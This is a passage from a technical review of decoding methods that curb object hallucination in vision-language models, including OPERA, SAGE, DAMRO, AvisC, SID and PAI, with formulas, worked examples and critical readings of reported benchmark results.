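Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each photograph. Objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up only about 30 per cent of the hallucinations. If a model hallucinates the same object after several differently worded passages, a particular full stop is unlikely to be the cause.

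Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replied directly to OPERA in *Intervening Anchor Token*. They estimated how likely each token is to pass its information on to others, and found higher values in captions with hallucinations. Their method reduces this propagation by adjusting the query-key calculation. They report that it lowers hallucination without extra running time, and conclude that penalising summary tokens is "not necessary". This is still compatible with Huang and colleagues' idea that relying too heavily on a few tokens does harm, because the method reduces the same reliance in a different way. But Tang and colleagues also argue that some concentration of attention is useful, since a model that spread its attention evenly would have trouble telling its inputs apart. A column in the attention matrix is therefore a normal feature of a language model and, by itself, weak evidence of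 an error.

### Computing the penalty

OPERA runs beam search with five partial texts and considers the five most probable next tokens for each, which makes 25 candidates. It calculates the penalty for a candidate in five steps:

1. Crop the attention matrix to a window of recently generated tokens, leaving out the image and the user's request.
2. For each pair of tokens, keep the largest weight from any head, and renormalise the results.
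3. Multiply every weight by 50, because the raw values are very small.
4. Multiply the scaled weights down each column, starting from the token's own row.
5. Take the largest of these products and subtract it from the candidate's logit.

In symbols, with $\omega_{i,j}$ for the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *t* for the position of the candidate,

$$\varphi=\max_j\prod_{i=j}^{t}\sigma\,\omega_{i,j}\qquad p(x_t)=\text{softmax}(z-\alpha\varphi)_{x_t}$$

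where *z* stands for the logits, σ is the scaling factor of 50, and α, normally 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Scaling turns a weight above 0.02 into a factor greater than 1, which enlarges the product, while a smaller weight shrinks it. The table compares a case where every later token gives the summary token a weight of 0.04 with one where the weight is always 0.01.

| Step | Product with weights of 0.04 | Product with weights of 0.01 |
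|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 |

The weights differ by a factor of four, but after five steps the products differ by a factor of about 1,000. Subtracting 32 from a logit divides the token's odds by e³², or roughly 80 trillion, so a strong column almost rules out that token.

The penalty can change the choice of word only if it differs between candidates. Suppose the column under the last full stop has reached 16, and the logits are 2.1 for "microwave" and 2.0 for "sink". Subtracting 16 from both logits would multiply both exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities would not change.

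OPERA therefore has to measure how much attention each candidate itself gives to the full stop. That row of the matrix exists only after the model has processed the candidate as part of the text, so OPERA has to run every candidate through the model. If "microwave" gives the full stop a weight of 0.04 and "sink" gives it 0.01, the penalty for "microwave" doubles to 32, the penalty for "sink" drops to 8, and "sink" wins easily. If "sink" had the larger weight, "microwave" would win instead. The calculation doesn't check the image, so OPERA depends entirely on the assumption that ungrounded words give more attention to summary tokens than grounded words do.

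### Returning to the summary token

A column stands out only after several rows. Just after a full stop, its product has only one or two factors, so an ordinary token can easily have a similar value. By the time the pattern is clear, the hallucinated word may already be in all five partial texts, and the penalty can only affect which of them is selected. Huang and colleagues call this delay hysteresis.

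OPERA uses a rollback rule. After each new token, it records which column has the largest product. If the same column has had the largest product at least 15 times among the recent tokens, OPERA returns to the summary token at the top of that column, discards everything after it, and chooses a different next token. It returns to the same place at most five times, after which it can go back one token further. Counting these repeats is more robust than setting a threshold for the product, because the size of the product varies between models.

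Suppose the model has written "The kitchen is tidy. In addition to the oven, there is a microwave on the counter next to". If the full stop has had the largest product for all 15 tokens since, OPERA goes back to it and excludes "In" as the next word. The new sentence might then start with "The oven". The rule changes how the sentence begins, and possibly what it is about, without identifying "microwave" as the mistake.

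Huang and colleagues' published examples fit this description. Many of their plain beam-search captions have a later passage beginning with "In addition to" or "In the background", where OPERA's versions often give more detail about the main subject. For a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal, beam search with LLaVA-1.5 later mentioned a bottle, a cup and a book, while OPERA described how the bananas lay in the bowl. These are selected cases, but they suggest that OPERA avoids some errors by making the model less likely to mention secondary objects.

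### The results of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested OPERA on four 7B models and 500 MSCOCO photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object when captions were limited to 512 tokens. It also includes results with only one of OPERA's two parts, taken from the paper's supplement.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Rollback only | Penalty only | OPERA |
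|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 46.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 41.8 | 36.2 |

OPERA had the lowest percentage for every model. Both the penalty and the rollback contributed, and the penalty usually contributed more, most clearly on Shikra. The improvement over beam search varied widely, with a drop of 14 percentage points for Shikra and 4 for LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-1.5, beam search did worse than greedy decoding on this measure, and OPERA beat greedy decoding by only 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. In a later test with three random samples of photographs, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* found almost no difference between beam search and OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 (18.7 and 18.0 per cent).

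OPERA reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated by less than it reduced the share of captions containing hallucinations. On Shikra, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 13.3 per cent with beam search to 12.1 per cent with OPERA, and on MiniGPT-4 it stayed at 9.5 per cent. If each affected Shikra caption still contained the same number of hallucinated objects, the model would have named about a fifth fewer objects in total. Alternatively, the remaining errors could have been concentrated in fewer captions. Huang and colleagues observed slightly shorter captions, which they attribute to the removal of hallucinated content.

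GPT-4V's ratings were more favourable. Huang and colleagues had it rate pairs of captions from beam search and OPERA on a ten-point scale. For LLaVA-1.5, OPERA raised the correctness score from 5.53 to 6.32 and left the detail score almost unchanged, at 5.15 and 5.16. Results for the other three models were similar, so the captions seem to have kept their useful detail even if they mentioned fewer objects. The ratings also reflected wrong colours, numbers and positions, which CHAIR does not measure.

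OPERA made little difference to yes-or-no questions. Switching from beam search to OPERA raised the average F1 on POPE from 84.9 to 85.4 for LLaVA-1.5, from 70.3 to 73.3 for MiniGPT-4, and by less than half a point for InstructBLIP and Shikra. An answer such as "Yes, there is a microwave in the image" is too short for a strong column to form, and an answer of fewer than 15 tokens cannot trigger the rollback. Huang and colleagues list answers of under 10 tokens as a limitation. They also say that OPERA struggles when the model misreads a shape or a colour, or when a learned association is so strong that the candidates include no good alternative.

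### Settings, text quality and cost

The results depend on the settings, and the best values differ between models. With two candidates per partial text, 41.2 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object. This rose to 44.6 per cent with five candidates and 49.0 per cent with eight, which was no better than ordinary beam search. Shikra's rate instead fell from 43.0 per cent with two candidates to 33.3 per cent with eight. It also varied with the scaling factor, from 45.4 per cent at 40 to 33.8 per cent at 60. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for all four models, which limits the scope for tuning. But their default settings score exactly the same in this analysis as in the main results, so they evidently compared the settings on the test photographs.

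The strength of the penalty, α, had less effect. LLaVA-1.5's result stayed between 44.6 and 47.6 per cent as α varied from 0.1 to 10, probably because the product grows exponentially. If a column's product doubles at every step, making α ten times smaller delays the same penalty by only three or four tokens.

OPERA did not noticeably damage the writing. GPT-4 rated LLaVA-1.5's captions for 1,000 photographs and gave them the same grammar score with OPERA as with beam search, 9.54 out of 10, and nearly identical scores for fluency and naturalness. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, was 11.7 with OPERA, 11.1 with beam search and 12.7 with greedy decoding. The rollback can also stop repetition, because repeated sentences produce columns at regular intervals. In one example, MiniGPT-4 repeatedly described the clean white interior of an oven, whereas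 with OPERA the caption ended after one sentence.

The method needs a lot of computation, although Huang and colleagues call it a "nearly free lunch" because it needs no training, data or additional model. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) measured 196 milliseconds per token with OPERA on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 18 for plain decoding, and found that OPERA used about 35 per cent more memory. In *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a caption took 24.7 seconds instead of 3.4.

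Huang and colleagues' published code includes a faster setting, with one candidate per partial text and a rollback threshold of 25. With only one candidate, the penalty cannot affect which word comes next in a given text, only how the five texts rank against each other.

### Summary tokens as checkpoints

SAGE, which Shukla and Kira published in March 2026, treats the same kind of token as a convenient moment to check the caption against the image. It does not measure which tokens attract attention. Instead, it uses a fixed list of punctuation marks and the conjunctions "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". Whenever the model writes one of these, SAGE carries out the following steps:

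1. Pick out the nouns, adjectives and compound noun phrases written since the last such token.
2. Take the token's attention to the image in the middle layers, from the head that attends to the image most, and mark the region it covers.
3. Use Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, to find the image regions that most influenced the model's logits for the selected words, and combine them into a second region.
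4. Divide the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together.
5. Strengthen the attention to the image if the result is above 0.5, and otherwise weaken it so that the model can draw on other areas.

For example, if the attention covers 40 patches, the Grad-CAM region covers 60, and 30 patches belong to both, the overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. SAGE would then weaken the current attention.

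SAGE checks a phrase after the model has written it. If the model has just written "a microwave" followed by a comma, SAGE can influence what follows the comma, but it cannot go back and remove "a microwave". High overlap also does not prove that the word is right. If the model has mistaken an oven for a microwave, both regions may cover the oven, and SAGE would then reinforce the error. Shukla and Kira acknowledge that the method can fail when both signals are wrong.

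The description of the adjustment is unclear. In the main text, multiplying the attention by a number above 1 strengthens it and multiplying by a number below 1 weakens it, but the appendix swaps the two labels. The text also refers to sharpening the attention, but multiplying doesn't do this. Multiplying weights of 0.2 and 0.1 by 1.8 gives 0.36 and 0.18, which increases the total attention but doesn't sharpen it, because one weight is still twice the other. Sharpening would require changing the scores before the softmax.

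The table gives the percentage of MSCOCO captions with a hallucinated object, averaged over token limits of 256 and 512. The last two columns give the results when SAGE intervened every ten tokens instead of at the listed tokens, and when it ran without Grad-CAM.

| Model | OPERA | SAGE | SAGE every ten tokens | SAGE without Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.2 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
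| Shikra | 37.2 | 24.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 39.9 | 49.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 46.7 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.7 | 21.1 | 34.6 | 38.3 |

SAGE did better than OPERA on all five models, by a wide margin on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Zhang and colleagues' saliency method did better than SAGE on Qwen2-VL-7B, reaching 20.1 per cent. Shukla and Kira do not report results for the uncorrected models, so the total reduction is unknown.

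Their figures for LLaVA-1.5 are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test of the settings, the same configuration scored 29.7 per cent at the 512-token limit. An average of 21.3 per cent across the two limits would therefore require a score of 12.9 per cent at 256 tokens. But the two scores should be almost the same, because LLaVA-1.5's detailed captions are usually around 100 words, well below either limit. Even 29.7 per cent would be much lower than OPERA's score.

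Intervening every ten tokens worked much less well, which Shukla and Kira take as evidence that summary tokens are the right places to intervene. But a fixed interval often falls in the middle of a phrase, before the noun that the check depends on. It may also produce a different number of interventions. A fairer control would intervene at phrase boundaries that attract little attention. Both weaker versions may even have done harm, since they scored worse on MiniGPT-4 than plain greedy decoding did in Huang and colleagues' test.

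Without Grad-CAM, SAGE strengthened attention whenever the attended region covered more than half of the picture. This rule is a crude substitute because a small object needs only a small region, so the comparison probably exaggerates the value of Grad-CAM. The comparison does show that the size of the attended region is a poor guide to grounding.

SAGE also did well on AMBER, a benchmark that measures how many of an image's objects a description mentions and how many it invents. On LLaVA-1.5, 6.9 per cent of the objects mentioned with SAGE were hallucinated, compared with 12.1 per cent with OPERA. SAGE's captions also covered more of the real objects, 57.2 per cent compared with 45.3, so its advantage did not come from naming fewer things. The additional computation increased decoding time by 10.8 per cent on average, mostly because of Grad-CAM, which runs only at the listed tokens.

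Short answers are a problem for SAGE, as they are for OPERA. The answer "yes" contains no comma or conjunction, so the check cannot influence it. Shukla and Kira therefore consider the method less suitable for brief visual questions, classification and multiple-choice tasks.

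## Subtracting the influence of background image tokens

OPERA's penalty covers only the generated text. Image encoders form attention sinks on background patches, known as outlier tokens, and DAMRO subtracts the influence of these tokens when the model chooses a word.

### Why encoders produce outlier tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) identified outliers by the norm, or length, of each output vector. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had one above 150. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had outliers.

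The affected patches looked much like their neighbours, so they added little information about the picture. To find out what the output vectors contained instead, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to make predictions from a single token.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (correct) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
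| Type of aircraft in the image (correct) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image (correct) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

An outlier token therefore holds less information about its own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large encoders learn to identify redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information. In the kitchen photograph, the token for a patch of bare wall might mainly encode that the room is a kitchen. When Darcet and colleagues trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the outliers disappeared from the image tokens. This supports the storage explanation, although they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce outliers.

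Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in another encoder, OpenCLIP, to a few neurons. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at the outlier positions, and copying their activity to another patch moved the outlier there. Switching the neurons off lowered the encoder's classification accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the encoder needs the information it keeps in the outlier tokens.

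*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original experiments on more encoders and found that some small ones have outliers too. It also found that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as in the second-largest DINOv2 model it examined. DAMRO selects tokens by attention, so it may pick some that lack the high norm Darcet and colleagues described.

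### From background patches to invented objects

Gong and colleagues suspect that the language model takes over the encoder's preference for outliers and neglects the local detail in other patches. A model that knows only that the room is a kitchen could easily add a microwave. To test the idea, they measured how far the two attention patterns agree:

$$H_i=\frac{|S_v(i)\cap S_l(i)|}{i}$$

Here $S_v(i)$ is the set of the *i* image tokens with the most attention in the encoder, and $S_l(i)$ is the corresponding set in the language model. If four of the top ten tokens are the same, $H_{10}$ is 0.4. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, the overlap was higher for hallucinated objects than for correct ones, especially among the first few tokens.

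A second measure, *F*, is the share of the language model's image attention that goes to the encoder's top three tokens:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\text{ATT}(L_v(j))}{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\text{ATT}(i)}$$

$L_v(j)$ is the position of the token ranked *j* in the encoder, and ATT is the attention that a position receives in the language model. Gong and colleagues chose three tokens because they received more than 99 per cent of the encoder's attention.

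The average *F* was 0.0605 for hallucinated objects and 0.0551 for correct ones, a gap of only about 10 per cent. For whole sentences, it was 0.0554 with a hallucination and 0.0539 without, a gap of 3 per cent. If the language model spread its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, the three outliers would get 3/576, or 0.0052. They therefore receive more than ten times their even share whether or not the model is right, but around 94 per cent of the image attention goes to other tokens.

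The paper gives no spread for these averages, so it is unclear how much the two groups overlap. Dividing by the total image attention corrects for the general decline in that total over a caption, but the share going to outliers could still change with a word's position. The comparison doesn't control for position or repeated mentions.

An experiment by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues raises further doubt about the causal claim. They moved the outliers of a LLaVA model's encoder into an extra token that they did not pass to the language model. The language model's attention to the image became visibly cleaner, but its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. On HallusionBench, the benchmark most concerned with hallucination, the score rose only from 28.6 to 29.4. Cleaner attention alone evidently did not make the model much more accurate, though none of the eight benchmarks tested for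 invented objects in captions, so DAMRO's explanation could still hold there.

### The subtraction step by step

DAMRO uses contrastive decoding, which chooses words after subtracting the logits of a second, deliberately impaired run of the model. Researchers first used it to compare a strong and a weak text-only model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) adapted it to images. That method, VCD, gives the second run a blurred or noisy picture, which encourages the model to fall back on its language prior. DAMRO gives the second run only the outliers:

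1. In the encoder's last attention layer, rank the patches by the attention they receive from the class token, the encoder's summary of the image.
2. Keep the top 10 tokens, or the top 4 for InstructBLIP, whose encoder has 256 patches.
3. Compute the logits for the next word with the full image.
4. Compute them again with the same text but only the selected image tokens.
5. Subtract part of the second set of logits from an enlarged version of the first.
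6. Discard implausible candidates and draw the next word at random from the rest.

In symbols,

$$p_t=\text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z^{\text{full}}-\alpha\,z^{\text{outlier}}\big)$$

where $z^{\text{full}}$ and $z^{\text{outlier}}$ are the two sets of logits and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is about to name an object in a room that has a plant but no clock.

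| Candidate | Logit, full image | Logit, outliers only | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 3.2 | 2.9 |
| plant | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 2.8 − 0.5 × 1.0 | 3.7 |

With the full image, "clock" scores slightly higher than "plant". "Clock" scores just as high when the model receives only background patches, but "plant" depends on the rest of the image, so the subtraction puts "plant" ahead. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "plant" would rise from 0.45 to 0.69.

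Subtraction can also promote implausible words. Suppose "violin" has a logit of −1 with the full image and −12 with the outliers alone. The formula gives 1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 12 = 4.5, which is higher than the score of either sensible candidate. The plausibility constraint prevents this by removing every candidate whose original probability is below a fraction β of the top candidate's. With β at 0.1, as in DAMRO, it removes any candidate whose original logit is more than about 2.3 below the highest. That excludes "violin", which is 4 below "clock", and keeps "plant", which is 0.2 below.

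DAMRO leaves the outliers in the main run, unlike EAZY, the method in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, which deletes the image tokens it suspects.

### When the subtraction favours the right word

The formula helps only under a condition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state explicitly. Let Δ be a candidate's logit in the full run minus its logit in the impaired run. The corrected logit is then the original plus αΔ, so the lead of a real object *A* over a false one *B* changes by

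$$\alpha(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)$$

In the example, Δ is 1.8 for "plant" and −0.2 for "clock", a difference of 2.0. Half of that difference turns a deficit of 0.2 into a lead of 0.8.

For the correction to help, the real object's logit must fall more than the false word's when the rest of the picture is missing. The false word does not have to be likely in that impaired run. This larger fall is far from guaranteed with outlier tokens, because global information about a scene also favours objects that are present. If the outliers alone gave "plant" a logit of 3.4, perhaps because the room looks likely to have plants, its corrected logit would be 1.5 × 2.8 − 0.5 × 3.4 = 2.5, and the lead of "clock" would grow from 0.2 to 0.4.

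### Results against random sampling

Gong and colleagues tested three 7B models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, with random sampling as the baseline in every test. They also ran two other contrastive methods, VCD and M3ID. M3ID leaves out the image in its second run. The POPE accuracies in the table are averages over the three settings. The MME total is the sum of the scores for questions about existence, number, position and colour, with a maximum of 800.

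| Model | Measure | Sampling | VCD | M3ID | DAMRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_s | 12.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| | POPE accuracy | 82.1 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| | MME total | 537 | 565 | 568 | 593 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CHAIR_s | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| | POPE accuracy | 84.6 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| | MME total | 517 | 577 | 567 | 587 |
| InstructBLIP | CHAIR_s | 7.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
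| | POPE accuracy | 78.8 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| | MME total | 407 | 408 | 472 | 426 |

DAMRO reduced the number of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 62 of 500 to 30. Even the uncorrected rate is low because the prompt asked for a short caption. GPT-4V also gave higher scores to DAMRO's answers on a set of 90 questions about 30 photographs. LLaVA-1.5's average score out of ten rose from 5.4 to 6.6 for accuracy and from 5.1 to 6.1 for detail, so the gain in accuracy did not come from vaguer answers.

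DAMRO's advantage over rival methods is small and inconsistent. On InstructBLIP, VCD had higher POPE accuracy than DAMRO, and M3ID had a much higher MME total. M3ID also had the highest accuracy on LLaVA-NeXT in POPE's adversarial setting, 85.8 per cent against DAMRO's 85.0. The paper's summary table understates M3ID's accuracy, giving 82.9 for LLaVA-1.5 and 80.9 for LLaVA-NeXT, while the detailed results average 84.5 and 87.1.

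The CHAIR scores for LLaVA-NeXT look odd as well. In the sampling baseline, 4.2 per cent of captions contain a hallucination, but 9.0 per cent of mentioned objects are hallucinated. Both figures can be right only if the affected captions have, on average, more than twice as many invented objects as an average caption has objects in total. The two columns may be swapped for this model, in which case VCD did better than DAMRO per caption, at 4.1 against 5.2.

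On InstructBLIP, DAMRO lowered the MME counting score from 75 to 65 and the position score from 68 to 61, but raised the scores for existence and colour. Gong and colleagues suggest that this model needs some of its outlier tokens for spatial reasoning. InstructBLIP's connecting network also compresses the 256 patches into 32 tokens that no longer correspond to single patches, and Gong and colleagues say they did not examine such networks in detail.

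### More "yes" answers

LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy rose almost entirely because the model correctly said "yes" more often about objects that were in the picture. Recall rose from 73.8 to 81.1 per cent, while precision hardly changed, from 88.6 to 88.8. The accuracy and recall in each setting can also be used to calculate how often the model said "yes" about an absent object, the error POPE is meant to detect.

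| POPE setting | False "yes", sampling | False "yes", DAMRO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Popular | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial | 14.2% | 17.0% |

DAMRO reduced these errors only for randomly chosen objects and made them more common in the popular and adversarial settings. The model overlooked fewer real objects, but it did not hallucinate less overall on this test.

The choice of baseline also matters. In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions from three datasets and found greedy decoding 3.3 percentage points more accurate than sampling, averaged over the three settings. DAMRO's gain over sampling was similar, at 3.2 points, although the two papers used different question sets. DAMRO's paper has no greedy baseline.

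The plausibility constraint may explain part of the gain, because it removes unlikely words whether or not the subtraction helps. Huo and colleagues tested VCD with and without the constraint on POPE's MSCOCO questions about randomly chosen objects. Ordinary sampling was right 84.9 per cent of the time, VCD 87.7 per cent, and VCD without the constraint 83.3 per cent. Other controlled tests of contrastive decoding also find that the constraint matters a great deal. Gong and colleagues varied the strength of the correction and the number of tokens but did not test the constraint separately.

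The best settings also depend on the task. For the LLaVA models, α was 0.5 for captions and 2 for the other benchmarks, while for InstructBLIP it was 1.5 for captions and 0.5 elsewhere. Performance fell when α was too high or too low, so a user with a new model would have to tune it.

### How much a few tokens contain

DAMRO's second run is meant to show what the model would write from misleading background information. To test that run by itself, Gong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only its top-ranked image tokens. The model wrote detailed descriptions in this test, so the hallucination rates are much higher than in the main results.

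| Image tokens kept | POPE accuracy, random setting | CHAIR_s | Real objects mentioned | MME total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | 58.6 | 61.4% | 472 |
| 10 | 80.2 | 50.6 | 60.5% | 473 |
| All 576 | 83.8 | 60.2 | 68.1% | 536 |

With a single token out of 576, the model answered POPE questions almost as accurately as with the whole image, which fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that outliers store global information. With ten tokens, it hallucinated in fewer captions than with all 576, but it also mentioned fewer real objects. DAMRO's second run is therefore a poor example of a hallucinating model, and subtracting it removes a lot of correct information along with the errors.

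Gong and colleagues instead conclude that the tokens contain substantial but inaccurate information. They point to captions in which the model added related objects, such as two cars and a handbag in a caption about a woman with an umbrella. Both readings are compatible with an improvement from DAMRO, since the correction depends on the difference between the two runs and not on how accurate the second run is. The CHAIR results for 5 and 100 tokens are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error, so some caution about the figures is sensible.

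### AvisC and SID choose opposite tokens

The class token's attention depends only on the image, so DAMRO contrasts the same ten patches for every word and every question. Two related methods instead use the language model's attention, which changes as the model generates text.

*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim et al., 2024) calls the tokens that attract too much of this attention "blind tokens". Its method, AvisC, ranks the language model's layers by how much attention they give to the image and keeps the top layers that together account for half of the total. It then averages each image token's attention over the heads in those layers, and counts tokens more than one standard deviation above the mean as blind. For the second run, AvisC replaces all the other image tokens with zeros, then applies the same subtraction and constraint as DAMRO.

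SID, the method in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, makes the opposite choice. After the third layer of LLaVA-1.5, it keeps only the 10 per cent of image tokens (about 58) that receive the least attention from the last position. The second run starts with the full picture but continues without the patches most relevant to the next word. Huo and colleagues want this run to make mistakes typical of the given image and text, such as naming an object that often appears in similar scenes.

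| | DAMRO | AvisC | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention used for the choice | Encoder's class token | Language model, layers with most image attention | Language model, one early layer |
| Tokens kept in the second run | Most attended | Most attended | Least attended |
| Number kept in LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | Varies | About 58 |
| New choice for each word | No | Yes | Yes |

The two papers disagree about which tokens carry the useful information. Woo and colleagues found that zeroing the blind tokens barely changed the model's answers, whereas zeroing all the others often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely. Huo and colleagues found that the model kept most of its accuracy when given only the most attended tokens, but performed close to chance (50 per cent) when given only the least attended ones. Woo and colleagues' comparison is uneven because blind tokens are a small minority, so zeroing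 the rest removes most of the image. In their 2024 version, they state that attention to blind tokens leads to hallucination, but in the 2025 version they present the link as a hypothesis.

Compared with sampling, AvisC raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.5 to 87.9 per cent in POPE's random setting, but only from 77.1 to 77.5 per cent in the adversarial setting. InstructBLIP's accuracy in the adversarial setting rose more, from 73.1 to 81.6 per cent. Counting scores fell for both models, though by less than the variation between runs.

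AvisC's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 depends on how it empties the other positions. In the random setting, accuracy was 87.9 with zeros and 88.5 with noise. With masking it was 84.8, almost the same as with no correction. Masking also isolates the blind tokens, and it worked on InstructBLIP, so much of the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 may come from the zeros or noise themselves.

Huo and colleagues tested SID on detailed captions and included greedy baselines, which makes their results easier to interpret. With greedy decoding, SID reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing a hallucinated object from 49.6 to 44.2 per cent, slightly below OPERA's 45.2. With sampling, the share fell from 51.3 to 45.0. On POPE's MSCOCO questions, greedy SID gained 4 percentage points in the adversarial setting but only half a point in the random one, where VCD did slightly worse than plain greedy decoding. SID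 took 668 seconds to answer one set of questions, while ordinary decoding took 494 and VCD took 904. SID was faster than VCD because its second run drops most image tokens after the first few layers.

They also tried keeping only the image tokens that received the least attention from the class token in the encoder. This did not reliably help, which they attribute to the class token having no information about the request or the text generated so far. DAMRO has the same limitation, although it keeps the most attended tokens, an option they did not test.

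### A direct comparison of the two choices

*CONCOR* compares the methods by checking the condition on Δ directly. In each question, the model sees one of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and chooses among five objects. *CONCOR* uses the logits from both runs before the plausibility constraint is applied. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, in questions with one correct answer, AvisC's subtraction favoured the real object over the false ones 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for SID and 41.6 per cent for VCD. SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 right ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong.

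In the answers AvisC corrected, the impaired run greatly lowered every candidate's logit. The real object's logit fell by 17.4 points and the strongest false candidate's by 16.2, and AvisC succeeded because of this small difference. These results do not support the idea that blind tokens promote false objects. The impaired run seems to work as a general measure of how much each word depends on the picture, which could explain why opposite choices of tokens can both help. The test does not include DAMRO, and picking from five listed objects is easier than writing a caption.

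*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, is closer to DAMRO's original idea. It moves the outliers' global information into register tokens and gives the second run only these registers from layer 10 onwards. On a caption test, contrasting with the registers reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucinated object from 27.0 to 19.7 per cent. The share was 21.7 per cent when the second run used only text, 23.0 per cent with a distorted image, and 25.0 per cent with a random selection of patches. This is some evidence that global information without local detail makes a good contrast. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the reduction was much smaller, from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent.

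### Encoders without a class token

DAMRO cannot rank patches by the class token's attention if the encoder has no class token, as with SigLIP2, which many recent vision-language models use. SigLIP2 still has outlier tokens, which *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found to be substantially more severe than those in DINOv2. The released versions of SigLIP2 also have no trained registers.

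One alternative is to rank image tokens by their norms. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for discarding redundant image tokens, does this within each encoder and selects a fixed share from the top. This avoids the need for a new threshold for every encoder, since norms that are extreme in one may be ordinary in another. A second option is to average the attention each patch receives from all the others, as Baxevanakis and colleagues did for two encoders without a class token. The two rankings may disagree, because high attention and a high norm do not always occur together, and nobody has shown which would suit DAMRO better. AvisC and SID avoid the problem by using only the language model's attention.

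An encoder trained with registers has few or no outliers among its patches, but a rule that always takes the top ten would still return ten tokens. Without the background spots, the class token's attention falls more on the objects, so DAMRO might subtract the evidence for what the model should describe. Merging neighbouring patches, as InternVL3.5 does, adds another complication because each outlier then shares a token with three ordinary patches. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that DAMRO may not apply to future models.

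## Changing the attention weights directly

DAMRO, AvisC and SID correct the logits after the model's main forward pass. Another group of methods instead changes the attention weights during that pass, usually to shift attention from the text tokens to the image tokens.

### Raising the scores of image tokens

Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so raising the image tokens' scores before the softmax function lowers the other tokens' weights. Multiplying the image tokens' weights after the softmax and dividing the row by its new total has the same effect. For example, tripling a weight this way is equivalent to adding log 3, or about 1.1, to its score.

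The first clear case is PAI, short for Pay Attention to Image. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, gave three models only the text they had written before a hallucinated object, without the picture. The models often named the same object again, which suggests that they had been continuing their own text. PAI therefore raises the score $s_j$ of every image token *j* whenever the model predicts a new token:

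$$\tilde s_j=s_j+\alpha\,|s_j|$$

The constant α sets the strength. The table shows a short row of four tokens before and after the edit, with α at 0.5.

| Token | Score | Weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink patch | 1.0 | 0.105 | 1.5 | 0.161 |
| wall patch | −1.0 | 0.014 | −0.5 | 0.022 |
| start-of-sequence token | 3.0 | 0.776 | 3.0 | 0.720 |
| "a" | 1.0 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.097 |

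The image attention mass rises from 0.12 to 0.18, mostly at the expense of the start-of-sequence token.

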